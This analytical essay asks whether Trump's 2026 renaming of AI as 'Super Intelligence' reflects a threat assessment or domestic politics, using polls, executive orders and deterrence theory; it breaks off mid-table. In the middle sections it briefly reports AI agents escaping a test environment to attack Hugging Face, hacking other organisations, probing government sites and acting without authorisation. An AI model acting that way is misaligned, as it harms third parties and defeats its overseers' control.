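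Snyder and Borghard give several reasons for the shortage of evidence. Leaders seldom commit themselves clearly, because they want to be able to change course. President Eisenhower's government, for example, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", and it would have been hard to show that it had broken that promise. Voters also care more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether it matches an earlier speech. They may be angry when their country looks weak, even if the leader never made a threat. Authoritarian governments, too, often don't understand how a democratic leader's threats might bind him at home, so they don't find the threats more credible.

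When voters punish a leader for backing down, it is also hard to tell whether they object to the empty threat or disagree with the policy. In 1898, Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda, a fort on the Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his uncompromising letters to the French, which looks like a deliberate attempt to make it harder for himself to back down. But the British public was already furious at the French, and members of his cabinet were pressing him to stand firm. If he had given way, voters might have punished him for the concession itself. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that had opposed a tough policy punished a leader for failing to carry out his threat.

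Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who expect a heavy punishment won't make threats they can't keep, so audience costs may be strongest when historians can't see them. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, and that historians can study what happens next. They also suspect that surveys exaggerate the effect, because researchers draw respondents' attention to the broken threat more than news coverage may. They cite a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information.

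The experiments are convincing evidence that people dislike an empty threat when they are shown one. The history suggests that leaders can usually avoid giving them a clear example. Vague language makes this easy, and a name is vaguer than any threat. If a president promised to block the release of every AI model that failed a certain test, voters could later check whether he had done it. If he merely calls AI "Super Intelligence", no later act would break his word, so voters would have nothing to punish him for.

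### What moved the White House in the Berlin Crisis

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, compared Soviet public statements, private statements and actions during the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. In those years the Soviet Union repeatedly pressed the United States, Britain and France to give up their position in West Berlin. The standard theory of audience costs implies that public threats should have impressed Washington most and private threats least. Katagiri and Min suspected that private statements would count for more than public ones, because a public statement has to serve many audiences at once and gets lost among thousands of others.

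They used over 18,000 declassified documents. For private statements, they used 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables from American diplomats. For public statements, they used 10,715 records of broadcasts and press releases that an American monitoring service had translated. They used another 3,726 documents from the White House to gauge what American officials thought. To measure actions, they found 91 hostile military events in the New York Times, 81 of which involved someone stopping or delaying military convoys and transports. Researchers marked a sample of the texts by hand for signs that the Soviet side was willing to use force. They then trained a statistical model on the sample and used it to classify the rest.

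Katagiri and Min then counted how many White House documents expressed concern about Soviet intentions each week, and estimated how much one more threat or hostile act raised that number above its average. The table shows their results for statements by senior Soviet figures, with ranges that cover estimates with and without adjustments for events such as American elections:

| One more | Immediate increase | Long-run increase |
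|---|---|---|
| hostile act | 4.5–5.8% | 11.6–14.9% |
| private threat | 2.1–3.3% | 5.4–8.4% |
| public threat | 0.7–1.1% | 1.8–2.8% |

The effect of public threats was too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. Public statements also varied more in how threatening they were, which fits the idea that Soviet leaders were addressing several audiences. In a later account for general readers, Min wrote that scholars relying on formal models and selected historical cases had been open to cherry-picking. Using nearly the whole archive reduces that risk.

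The study is limited to what worried the White House and doesn't measure whether the Soviet threats were sincere. Katagiri and Min also assumed that when threats and White House concern rose in the same week, the threats had helped cause the concern. The study covers only one crisis between two nuclear powers, in which the question was whether one of them would use force. A government's views on a new technology may come across differently. Still, if public threats about nuclear war barely worried the White House, an observer should be cautious about reading much into a change in a government's public vocabulary.

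Observers can misread actions too, even conspicuous ones, if they can think of another reason for them. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, President Nixon's administration put American forces on high alert to show the Soviet Union that it was serious. Katagiri and Min recount that many Soviet leaders thought Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

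### A worked example

Probability theory shows how much such rival explanations matter. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain government fears advanced AI. Governments that fear it use an alarming word for it 80% of the time, but governments that don't fear it still use the word 60% of the time, perhaps because it sounds impressive. Half of the governments that fear AI would act against their own interests in some way, such as by delaying a profitable AI system they badly want to use, but only 5% of the others would.

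It is easiest to imagine 1,000 governments, of which 300 fear AI and 700 do not:

| Evidence | Fearful governments that show it | Other governments that show it | Chance that a government showing it is fearful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming word | 240 | 420 | 36% |
| Costly act | 150 | 35 | 81% |

Of the 660 governments that use the alarming word, 240 (36%) are afraid, so hearing it barely raises the observer's initial estimate of 30%. Only 185 governments take the costly act, and 150 of them (81%) are afraid.

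The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. For the word, it is 80 divided by 60, or about 1.3. For the act, it is 50 divided by 5, or 10. The word is the weaker sign of fear, even though fearful governments use it more often than they perform the act, because so many other governments use it too.

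The starting estimate also matters. If the observer had begun at 10% instead of 30%, the costly act would have raised the estimate to only 53%, and the word to 13%. The absence of a costly act doesn't prove that a government is calm, since half of the fearful governments in this example don't take one. It lowers the estimate from 30% to 18%.

Repeating the word "superintelligence" adds little evidence of what a government believes. An observer can combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if they are independent of each other. If a president chooses the word and a hundred officials use it because they were told to, their uses are not independent, and the observer has evidence of only one decision.

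### Why a universal label says nothing about any one case

A word is least informative when people must use it for everything. The American order keeps the old definition, so an agency must use "Super Intelligence" for both a spam filter and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Because the agency is certain to use the term whether the system is dangerous or harmless, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and the name gives readers no reason to change their beliefs about the system. Similarly, in Farrell and Gibbons's model, a rational listener ignores what a sender says if the sender would say the same thing whatever the truth is.

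Readers would learn little from even a frightening label if an agency had to apply it to every AI system, including spam filters. But a dull label can be very informative if officials apply it selectively. "Category 3" would be a useful warning if an agency gave that label only to systems that had failed a safety test.

The order also takes a choice away from officials. Before it, an official who wrote "superintelligence" in a government report had chosen that word over "AI", and a reader could reasonably ask why. Now the official term shows only that the writer followed the order. An official who wants to single out a dangerous system has to add details, such as its name, the harm it could do and how likely that harm is.

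Nobody required Trump to adopt the name, so his decision may be evidence of what he believed or wanted. A reader can ask how likely he would have been to choose the name for each possible reason. The thousands of documents in which officials now have to repeat the name add nothing to that evidence.

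## What is the case that the word reports a real assessment of danger?

Trump's order and speech contain no threat assessment, so the case that the word reports one depends on what his government knew and did by the time he chose it. That record is fairly strong. In the summer before the renaming, an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone took two of Anthropic's models off the market, gave an intelligence agency the job of judging new ones, and learned that AI agents had broken into real companies' computers. Five days after the order, Trump put his intelligence chief in charge of AI policy. On this reading, he renamed the technology because officials had come to see it as far more formidable than its old name suggested.

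The intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, has come closest to making this case in public. Eastern Eye quotes him describing AI as "both an opportunity and a threat" and giving that as a reason to get a firm grip on it. He oversees the agencies that write the government's threat assessments, so his use of "threat" deserves some weight, even though he did not name a harm.

### Why policy changed in 2026

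The Trump administration began with little interest in AI's dangers. Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Trump told officials in January 2025 to end all of President Biden's measures for regulating advanced AI. That July, the White House published an action plan that described AI as a race for "global dominance" and called for fewer regulatory barriers.

Klare dates a more cautious policy to June 2026 and gives several reasons for it. Advanced models had evaded limits their programmers had set. The Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic over who decides how the military may use the company's models. Anthropic had revealed that its model Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in existing software that attackers could use to break into sensitive computer systems.

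Anthropic and the administration at first tried to restrict access to Mythos. Experts soon realised that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar models or would have them shortly. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, wrote that Beijing "may be closer to developing its own Mythos than many U.S. policymakers hope". Defence against AI-assisted hacking then became a national security priority.

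This history supports the view that the word reports a real assessment of danger. In Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, a sender who wants people to worry less than the facts warrant is believable when it does warn them. The Trump administration wanted fast growth and few rules, so its precautions are better evidence of fear than the same precautions would be from a government that had always wanted to regulate.

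The U.S. intelligence agencies' public assessment is weaker evidence. It was released on 18 March 2026 (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026) and used information available up to 14 March. The agencies wrote that AI and quantum computing create risks that "require serious analysis and mitigation from the outset". They reported that AI had already influenced the choice of targets in recent wars and could affect cyber attack and defence. But in their section on cyber threats, they discussed Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers and ransomware gangs without mentioning AI.

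They are more specific about quantum computers. They say that a machine no country has yet built could break the encryption now in use and expose financial, health and government data. They give no comparable account of how AI might do damage. Perhaps they kept their AI concerns for classified briefings, or perhaps they only became seriously worried after March. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the agencies have sought a bigger role in evaluating advanced models because of the risks to cybersecurity and national security.

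### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He wrote that advanced AI makes the country stronger but raises "new national security considerations". His instructions were more urgent than this phrase suggests. He gave officials 30 days to make cyber defence a priority for military, intelligence and civilian government systems, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, through which the government and companies would look for software flaws and coordinate repairs.

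Under Section 3, officials had to create a classified process within 60 days for measuring models' ability to carry out advanced cyber operations, and decide what level of ability should cause concern. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, would designate any model above that level a "covered frontier model". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

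This procedure is much closer to a threat assessment than anything in the September order. Officials test a particular model against a threshold, and a named official is responsible for the judgement. But the tests cover only cyber ability, so a model would not qualify for being able to help someone make a pathogen. Outsiders can't see the results.

The precautions are limited, which counts against the view that the word reports a danger. Trump ruled out any compulsory licence or government approval for new models. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* objected that he ordered no concrete measures to make AI itself more secure. It also noted that he had no power to enforce early access, which may be why he made it voluntary. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the order, which presents AI mostly as a weapon against danger, officials said their one goal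 was to deploy the "best and safest tech" quickly against all threats.

Officials reviewed a draft of the voluntary arrangement with companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire, who studies technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, complained of "secret, voluntary rules". Officials may have been protecting sensitive findings, but they might equally have wanted to avoid criticism from outside experts.

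The strongest evidence that the word reflects a real assessment of danger is the government's restriction of Anthropic's models in June. Forlini reports that the government effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls. It then worked with the company to improve security before the models became available. Officials wanted America to win a race with China, so their decision to hold back a leading American company's products is hard to explain if they thought the products were harmless.

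Another possible explanation is that some officials were readier to restrict Anthropic than other companies because of an earlier dispute. In February, Anthropic had insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a cyber model later that month. Forlini mentions no export controls on either. That difference could reflect the dispute, or officials could have learned from the Anthropic case and dealt with the problem earlier.

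### AI agents that reached real systems

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later confirmed that its models had hacked into other organisations three times. SiliconANGLE reported that members of Congress responded to the OpenAI attack by calling for a government-controlled "kill-switch". In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government sites.

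Officials also had evidence of deliberate misuse. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) describes a September report in which Anthropic found that the Iranian regime had used the company's models to track and target US Navy ships. The report also linked a Chinese operation to attempts to recruit Uyghurs as spies.

After these cases, officials could cite real victims instead of relying on forecasts. In the break-outs, the agents had also acted without human authorisation, which is part of what campaigners fear from superintelligence. But an agent can cause a serious breach with abilities well short of Bostrom's definition.

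An incident could have influenced Trump's choice of name only if he had heard about it before he chose. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies often disclosed break-outs weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The Hugging Face attack, however, was public knowledge well before he asked his followers for a new name on 19 September.

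### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its job is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

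The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* cites Wall Street Journal and Politico descriptions of a copy of the force's charter, which lists biosecurity, the water supply, banking, energy, transport, farming and the emergency services as areas of concern. The force may also consider a law requiring AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and about users who bypass a model's safeguards. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report should also cover civil liberties and the possible harm from excessive regulation.

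Trump's choice of Clayton as AI czar gives some support to the view that the word reports a danger. David Sacks, who previously held the informal title, is a venture capitalist, and replacing him with the director of national intelligence suggests a greater interest in security. But Clayton had been intelligence chief for only a few months, and before that he was a Wall Street lawyer who ran the SEC in Trump's first term. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) notes that he has no background in the technology industry. Trump may have chosen him more for personal reasons than for his intelligence post. In Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, Clayton describes the president's request as making sure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that the American people's interests come first.

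At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted its charter, which started the 120-day period that ends on about 12 February 2027. Its leaders also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the report's three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last seems to include whether people can keep AI systems under control.

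The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate reporting incidents late or "a failure to take responsibility". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But they discussed no new laws or rules, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, questioned whether the force would produce real protections or serve as public relations.

The force met again on 12 November. According to CNA, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, and members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The force does not appear to have published interim findings.

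The force's timetable makes the danger reading harder to support. If Trump had chosen the name because of a broad assessment of AI's dangers that his advisers had already completed, they would have had less reason to commission a new assessment two weeks later. They might have wanted an update or a version for a wider group of officials. But the force's report can't have influenced a name that Trump chose before the force existed.

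Decisions about Clayton's own office are also evidence that the government was not greatly alarmed. In August 2025 his predecessor announced a plan to cut its staff by nearly half and fold its biosecurity and cyber threat centres into other parts of the office. MeriTalk's *Clayton Says ODNI Should Act as ‘Board of Directors’ Over Intel Community* reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand urged Clayton to restore those centres at his confirmation hearing in July 2026. He promised only to assess whether they needed more resources. The cuts came before the year's worst incidents, so they are weak evidence of what officials thought by September, but a badly frightened government might have hurried to reverse them.

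### Fear as a reason to race

Trump's government wants America to develop AI as fast as possible. That is compatible with thinking AI is dangerous if, as Clayton argues, a rival's AI would be more dangerous. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that the Korea Times quotes. "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries." He argued that being first would put America in a better position to deal with those risks. He told the television channel CNBC on 16 October that AI "amplifies" the existing danger of cyberattacks on water, electricity and national defence, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all have significant technical ability.

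A government can consistently believe that both its own AI and a rival's are dangerous, and still race. Suppose officials face this choice, with numbers invented for illustration:

| Policy | Chance that a rival gets there first | Chance of a disaster caused by American AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 50% | 5% |
| Race | 20% | 10% |

Racing raises the chance of a disaster at home from 5% to 10%, but it lowers the chance of a rival's victory by 30 percentage points. If officials think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will race. Since the 30-point reduction is six times the 5-point increase, they will prefer to slow down only if they think the disaster would be more than six times as bad as the rival's victory.

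The result depends on how the rival reacts and on what kind of disaster officials have in mind. If the rival speeds up in response, racing might lower the rival's chance of victory by only 10 points, and officials should then slow down if the disaster would be more than twice as bad as a rival victory. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled machine could kill everyone may consider that hundreds of times worse than a Chinese lead. So Clayton's argument is more convincing for a government that mainly fears hostile states than for one that fears superintelligence itself.

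A government that races to develop AI may still fear it, but racing isn't evidence of fear. A government that saw AI only as a source of wealth and power would race too, and the intelligence agencies wrote in March that leadership in AI gives the United States "first-mover advantage". A precaution that a government would take only if it feared AI would be better evidence.

On 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. It tells them to adopt AI faster, but also to make sure that the systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable", as quoted in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It also directs them to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Fear of advanced AI would explain both precautions, but so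 would ordinary prudence, since any army wants equipment it can control and any country wants to keep valuable technology from its rivals.

Clayton has made the same argument using the new name. After prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer in October of hiding a recording device in one of the company's offices, Clayton said the case showed why "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". The danger he described is that America might lose its lead, and he did not suggest that the technology would be dangerous in American hands.

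### The fears were older than the word

The main objection to reading the word as an assessment of danger is that officials expressed their concerns clearly without it. The intelligence agencies used the term "AI" in March, and Trump used "AI" and "frontier models" throughout Executive Order 14409. His officials worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and agents that escape their limits, none of which requires a machine that surpasses people in practically every field.

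Officials had just created a term for models that might be dangerous. Under the June order, the NSA can call a model a "covered frontier model" only after judging that its cyber abilities exceed the classified threshold. Unlike "Super Intelligence," that term refers to particular models. If Trump had wanted a more forceful word for dangerous AI, he could have renamed that category.

Since the order, officials have used the new name when warning of threats. The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the founding memorandum, dated 13 October, on the "misuse of SI" by foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the task force would keep "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology, according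 to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). But these statements would mean the same with "AI" in place of "SI". The department had already announced an Artificial Intelligence Task Force in January, and the new group has taken over its work.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent shows how an official can take one danger seriously and reject another. The June order made him one of the officials responsible for developing the classified tests of AI models, yet in an interview published on 3 October he called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, according to Bloomberg. His department's work on cyber defence is evidence that the government worries about hackers, but not that he or the president worries about the machines that researchers call superintelligence.

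### Could briefings have changed the president's mind?

Those who think the word reports a danger can reply that presidents don't always choose words the way analysts do. Trump may have heard for months about Mythos, the NSA's tests and the attack on Hugging Face, and concluded that "artificial intelligence" was too weak a name for something so powerful. He might then have talked about the technology's power in public and left the dangers to his intelligence officials. The timing fits this explanation, and cyber experts' earlier use of other words doesn't rule it out.

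If that is what happened, the briefings might have convinced him that AI was more dangerous, or only that it was more capable. The second would be enough to explain his stated reasons, that the new name is more accurate and sounds better. A historian would therefore need evidence connecting a frightening briefing to the name, as well as evidence that he received one.

The most useful record would be a note or message from before 19 September in which Trump or an adviser proposed a new name because of a particular harm. His daily intelligence briefings could show what he had heard by then, and the NSA's first designations could show which models worried its analysts and when. The broad definition would be weaker evidence against the danger reading if early drafts of the order applied "Super Intelligence" only to systems that the NSA considered dangerous, and lawyers later extended it to all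 AI to avoid rewriting the statutes. If the drafts gave only prestige and the sound of the words as reasons for the name, even alarming briefings would do little to explain it.

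## What is the case that the word is aimed at voters and industry at home?

Trump chose the name shortly before a congressional election, when most American voters distrusted AI and disliked how he was handling it. A wish to improve an unpopular technology's image explains why he let his social media followers vote on the name, and his officials' worries about cyberattacks don't. He gave that wish as one of his reasons, and in the same weeks he called warnings about AI a hoax and defended the companies that build it.

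### How unpopular AI was

On 29 September, the day Trump signed the order, Quinnipiac University released a poll of registered voters, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). In it, 71% preferred candidates who support stricter "guardrails", or limits, on AI. Tim Malloy, who analyses the university's polls, paraphrased the question in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) as whether people would rather vote for someone who wants guardrails and a slower pace or for someone who is "more go, go, go". The answer shows a general preference for caution but doesn't show which rules people would accept.

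Nearly three-quarters of the voters also opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Tom's Hardware reports 73% for what appears to be the same question but does not name the pollster.

Trump's ratings were worse on AI than on most subjects. NOWnews' *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」*, a Taiwanese report on the Quinnipiac poll, says that 25% approved of his handling of AI and 58% disapproved. His approval was 28% on the war with Iran and 31% on the economy. The poll ran from 24 to 27 September and had a margin of error of 3.8 points.

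When Quinnipiac asked which party would handle AI better, 42% chose the Democrats and 29% the Republicans. The other 29% saw no difference or had no opinion, a larger share than on any of the six other issues it asked about. Many voters had not yet linked AI to a party, so a president could still hope to win them over.

A day later Quinnipiac University published a separate poll of adults, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The question differs from the one about data centres, although the percentages match. Some 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

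Trump first asked his followers for a new name on 19 September, too early to have been reacting to these two polls, but many Americans already opposed data centres. In March, 65% of the 1,397 adults in an earlier Quinnipiac poll opposed a local data centre, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). The New York Times and Siena University polled 1,503 likely voters in early September, and 61% opposed building data centres for AI anywhere in the country. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that Trump's own 2024 voters were almost evenly split, with 49% in favour and 47% against.

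The public may have turned against data centres more than against AI itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* put opposition to local data centres at 61%, up 12 points since February and March, while broader views of AI stayed stable. Renaming AI would do little to win over people who object to a data centre's noise or water use.

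Two October polls show how far the worry extended into Trump's own party. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a national poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% of adults said AI was bad for society. In Georgia, the University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely voters between 7 and 15 October for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), and nearly seven in ten wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. The table combines these with Quinnipiac's question about local data centres:

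| View | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose a data centre in their community (Quinnipiac) | 55% | 76% | 85% |
| AI is bad for society (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 47% | 58% | 63% |
| High risk that AI causes human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 24% | 34% | 40% |
| Government should regulate AI more (Georgia only) | 61% | not reported | 82% |

In the week of Trump's first naming poll, the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Jon Husted began trying to calm worries about data security and data centres, according to Gândul's Romanian report *Trump vrea să schimbe termenul de „inteligență artificială”*.

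### Five weeks before an election

Trump asked for a new name 45 days before the 3 November midterm elections and signed the order 35 days before them. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributed the Senate result to voters' frustration with Trump, and AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* named high prices, the war with Iran and corruption in government as the main grievances. Neither result shows whether the new name won or lost any votes.

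AI was a minor issue for most people. TechRadar notes that voters in the Siena poll put the economy and foreign policy well ahead of data centres. Trump is therefore less likely to have renamed AI mainly to save his majority, though renaming it took so little effort that even a small benefit could have justified it. NOWnews reports that when a reporter asked him on 29 September whether his support for AI and data centres might hurt Republicans in November, he replied that he only had to do the right thing.

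Two other dates fit badly with a purely electoral motive. Trump was still scolding a television presenter over the word on 28 November, after the campaign had ended. And Gândul reports that in late 2025, long before the autumn polls, he had already suggested "supreme intelligence" and said that the decision belonged to the industry's leaders. That was also before Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which weakens the idea that frightening briefings made him want a grander name.

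The remark fits better with a president who likes superlatives and thinks the name belongs to the companies. The election may have affected when he acted, and the polls may have made an old idea more attractive.

### "The other word is a fake word"

Trump's explanation is mostly about how the old name sounds. He told the General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and a week later he told reporters, "We're using the word super because the other word is a fake word," as Tom's Hardware reports. But "artificial" can also mean made by people, as in artificial light, which describes AI correctly.

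The way he picked the replacement suggests the same concern. On 20 September he removed "Supreme Intelligence" from his poll. He blames its poor showing on its "relationship to the Supreme Court" in Hindustan Times' *‘Superior’ or ‘Extreme Intelligence’?*, while Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026) says the name had angered some of his religious followers. On 21 September he offered a choice between "super" and "superior". The New Republic's *Trump Tells U.N. He’s Renaming AI Based on a Social Media Poll* reports that "super" won by 30 percent and ridicules the exercise as a poll of his fans.

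The vote is the best evidence that Trump chose the word for an audience. An analyst naming a danger would want to know which systems the term covers and what they could do, and neither question came up in the voting. But the voters were Trump's own followers, who already liked him, so the vote was a strange way to find out what would persuade the independents who distrusted him on AI. It makes more sense as a way of involving his supporters, which is how Foster expects politicians to use symbolic orders.

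In the same days, Trump rejected the warnings about AI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump opens poll proposing new name for artificial intelligence* reports that he had called safety concerns about AI a "hoax" earlier that week and had written that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also accused critics of AI and data centres of seeking the industry's "destruction" and promised not to "stand by and let this happen". When a reporter asked him on 29 September why people should not worry about AI, he answered, according to NOWnews, that the industry had people who love the country and the world.

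The president did say at the United Nations that "we have to be careful". A president might also call a warning a hoax in public but take it seriously in private, and the export controls on Anthropic's models suggest that somebody in his government took it seriously. His public statements are still hard to reconcile with the idea that he meant the name as a warning.

Trump renames things often. The Week reports that his second-term White House had already tried to rename the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario, and that neither name had changed. He also added his name to the Kennedy Center, a theatre complex in Washington. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 11% of Americans supported that change and 71% opposed it, according to The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*.

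This habit of renaming things makes the new name for AI weaker evidence of fear. In the invented example of 1,000 governments, an unafraid government would use the alarming word 60% of the time, and hearing it raised the chance that a government was afraid from 30% to 36%. If a leader who enjoys renaming things would use the word 75% of the time even when unafraid, the chance rises only to 31%.

### What AI companies gain and lose

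A name that makes a product sound more capable helps the people selling it. The German broadcaster DW, quoted in The Week, thought the change might suit the large American companies because they want to "play up their advanced models". Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer at the University of Melbourne, told the BBC that the term exaggerates what AI can do now.

Elon Musk, one of the executives at the White House on 29 September, adopted the term in Trump's presence, according to Tom's Hardware. The heads or representatives of six companies signed an accord with "Super Intelligence" in its title. Trump credited the change of term to "the biggest, the smartest, the greatest people anywhere in the world", by which he probably meant his guests. An executive loses nothing by using the president's preferred term in front of him, so its use there doesn't show that the industry had asked for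 it. Mark Zuckerberg is the clearest case of a signatory who already liked the word, since Meta had named its AI division after superintelligence in 2025.

The companies also have reasons to dislike the term. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its planned share sale. After telling investors this, a company may not want the government to call its ordinary chatbot by the name researchers use for the AI they fear. If the company used the name too, investors could later accuse it of exaggerating. The official term also doesn't help a company stand out, because it covers competitors' products and spam filters as well.

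AI companies were also spending heavily on politics. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that super PACs with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on the 2026 races, on candidates of both parties. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on an election if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. The article also describes a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters of whom said such money would make them less likely to support a candidate. That figure needs some caution because one of the poll's two sponsors, Guardrails Action, campaigns for strong AI rules.

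If open support from the AI industry puts voters off, a politician has a reason to please the industry in ways that look harmless, such as giving its technology a flattering name. No public document shows that Trump had this in mind. On the same day, he gave the companies an agreement that let them police themselves, which was worth much more to them, so if he wanted to please them, the new name added little.

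### Securitisation, and something close to its reverse

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explain how leaders use alarming language to change what a government may do. They call this process securitisation. A speaker says that something valued, such as the nation, faces a threat to its survival, and that the government must take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The attempt to securitise the issue succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts this claim.

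Suppose a minister announces that hackers could destroy the country's banks within days and asks for the power to search computers without a warrant. He presents the hackers as a threat to the survival of the nation's economy, and the searches as the exceptional measure it requires. Parliament decides whether he succeeds. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde study how such a claim affects people and leave aside whether the threat is real, so the minister could be lying, or he could be right and badly frightened.

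Trump used "superintelligence" to praise AI, although campaigners had spent years connecting the word with human extinction. He did not say that AI threatened anyone's survival, and he did not ask for emergency powers over the companies. He wanted people to feel proud of the technology and leave its makers alone.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde use "desecuritisation" for the opposite process, in which people stop treating an issue as an emergency and go back to ordinary argument about it. Trump's renaming comes close to that. But when he accused critics of wanting to destroy the AI industry and promised not to stand by, he was describing people who wanted AI regulated as a threat to an industry that he thought must survive.

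### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September, the day after Trump's speech to the General Assembly, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill they had announced earlier in the month. It also uses the word "superintelligence", but as a warning. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity.

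The first half of this definition resembles Bostrom's, but the second half adds a criterion his lacks, under which a system could qualify by being dangerous enough, however narrow its abilities. Sanders and Casar would also ban systems with what they call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. A machine could do any of these while being worse than a person at most other things, so this part of the ban would cover systems well short of superintelligence.

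The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it. Tom's Hardware likens the penalty for building a banned system to the one for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The new department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

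The two uses of the word in one week had almost nothing in common:

| | Sanders and Casar | Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
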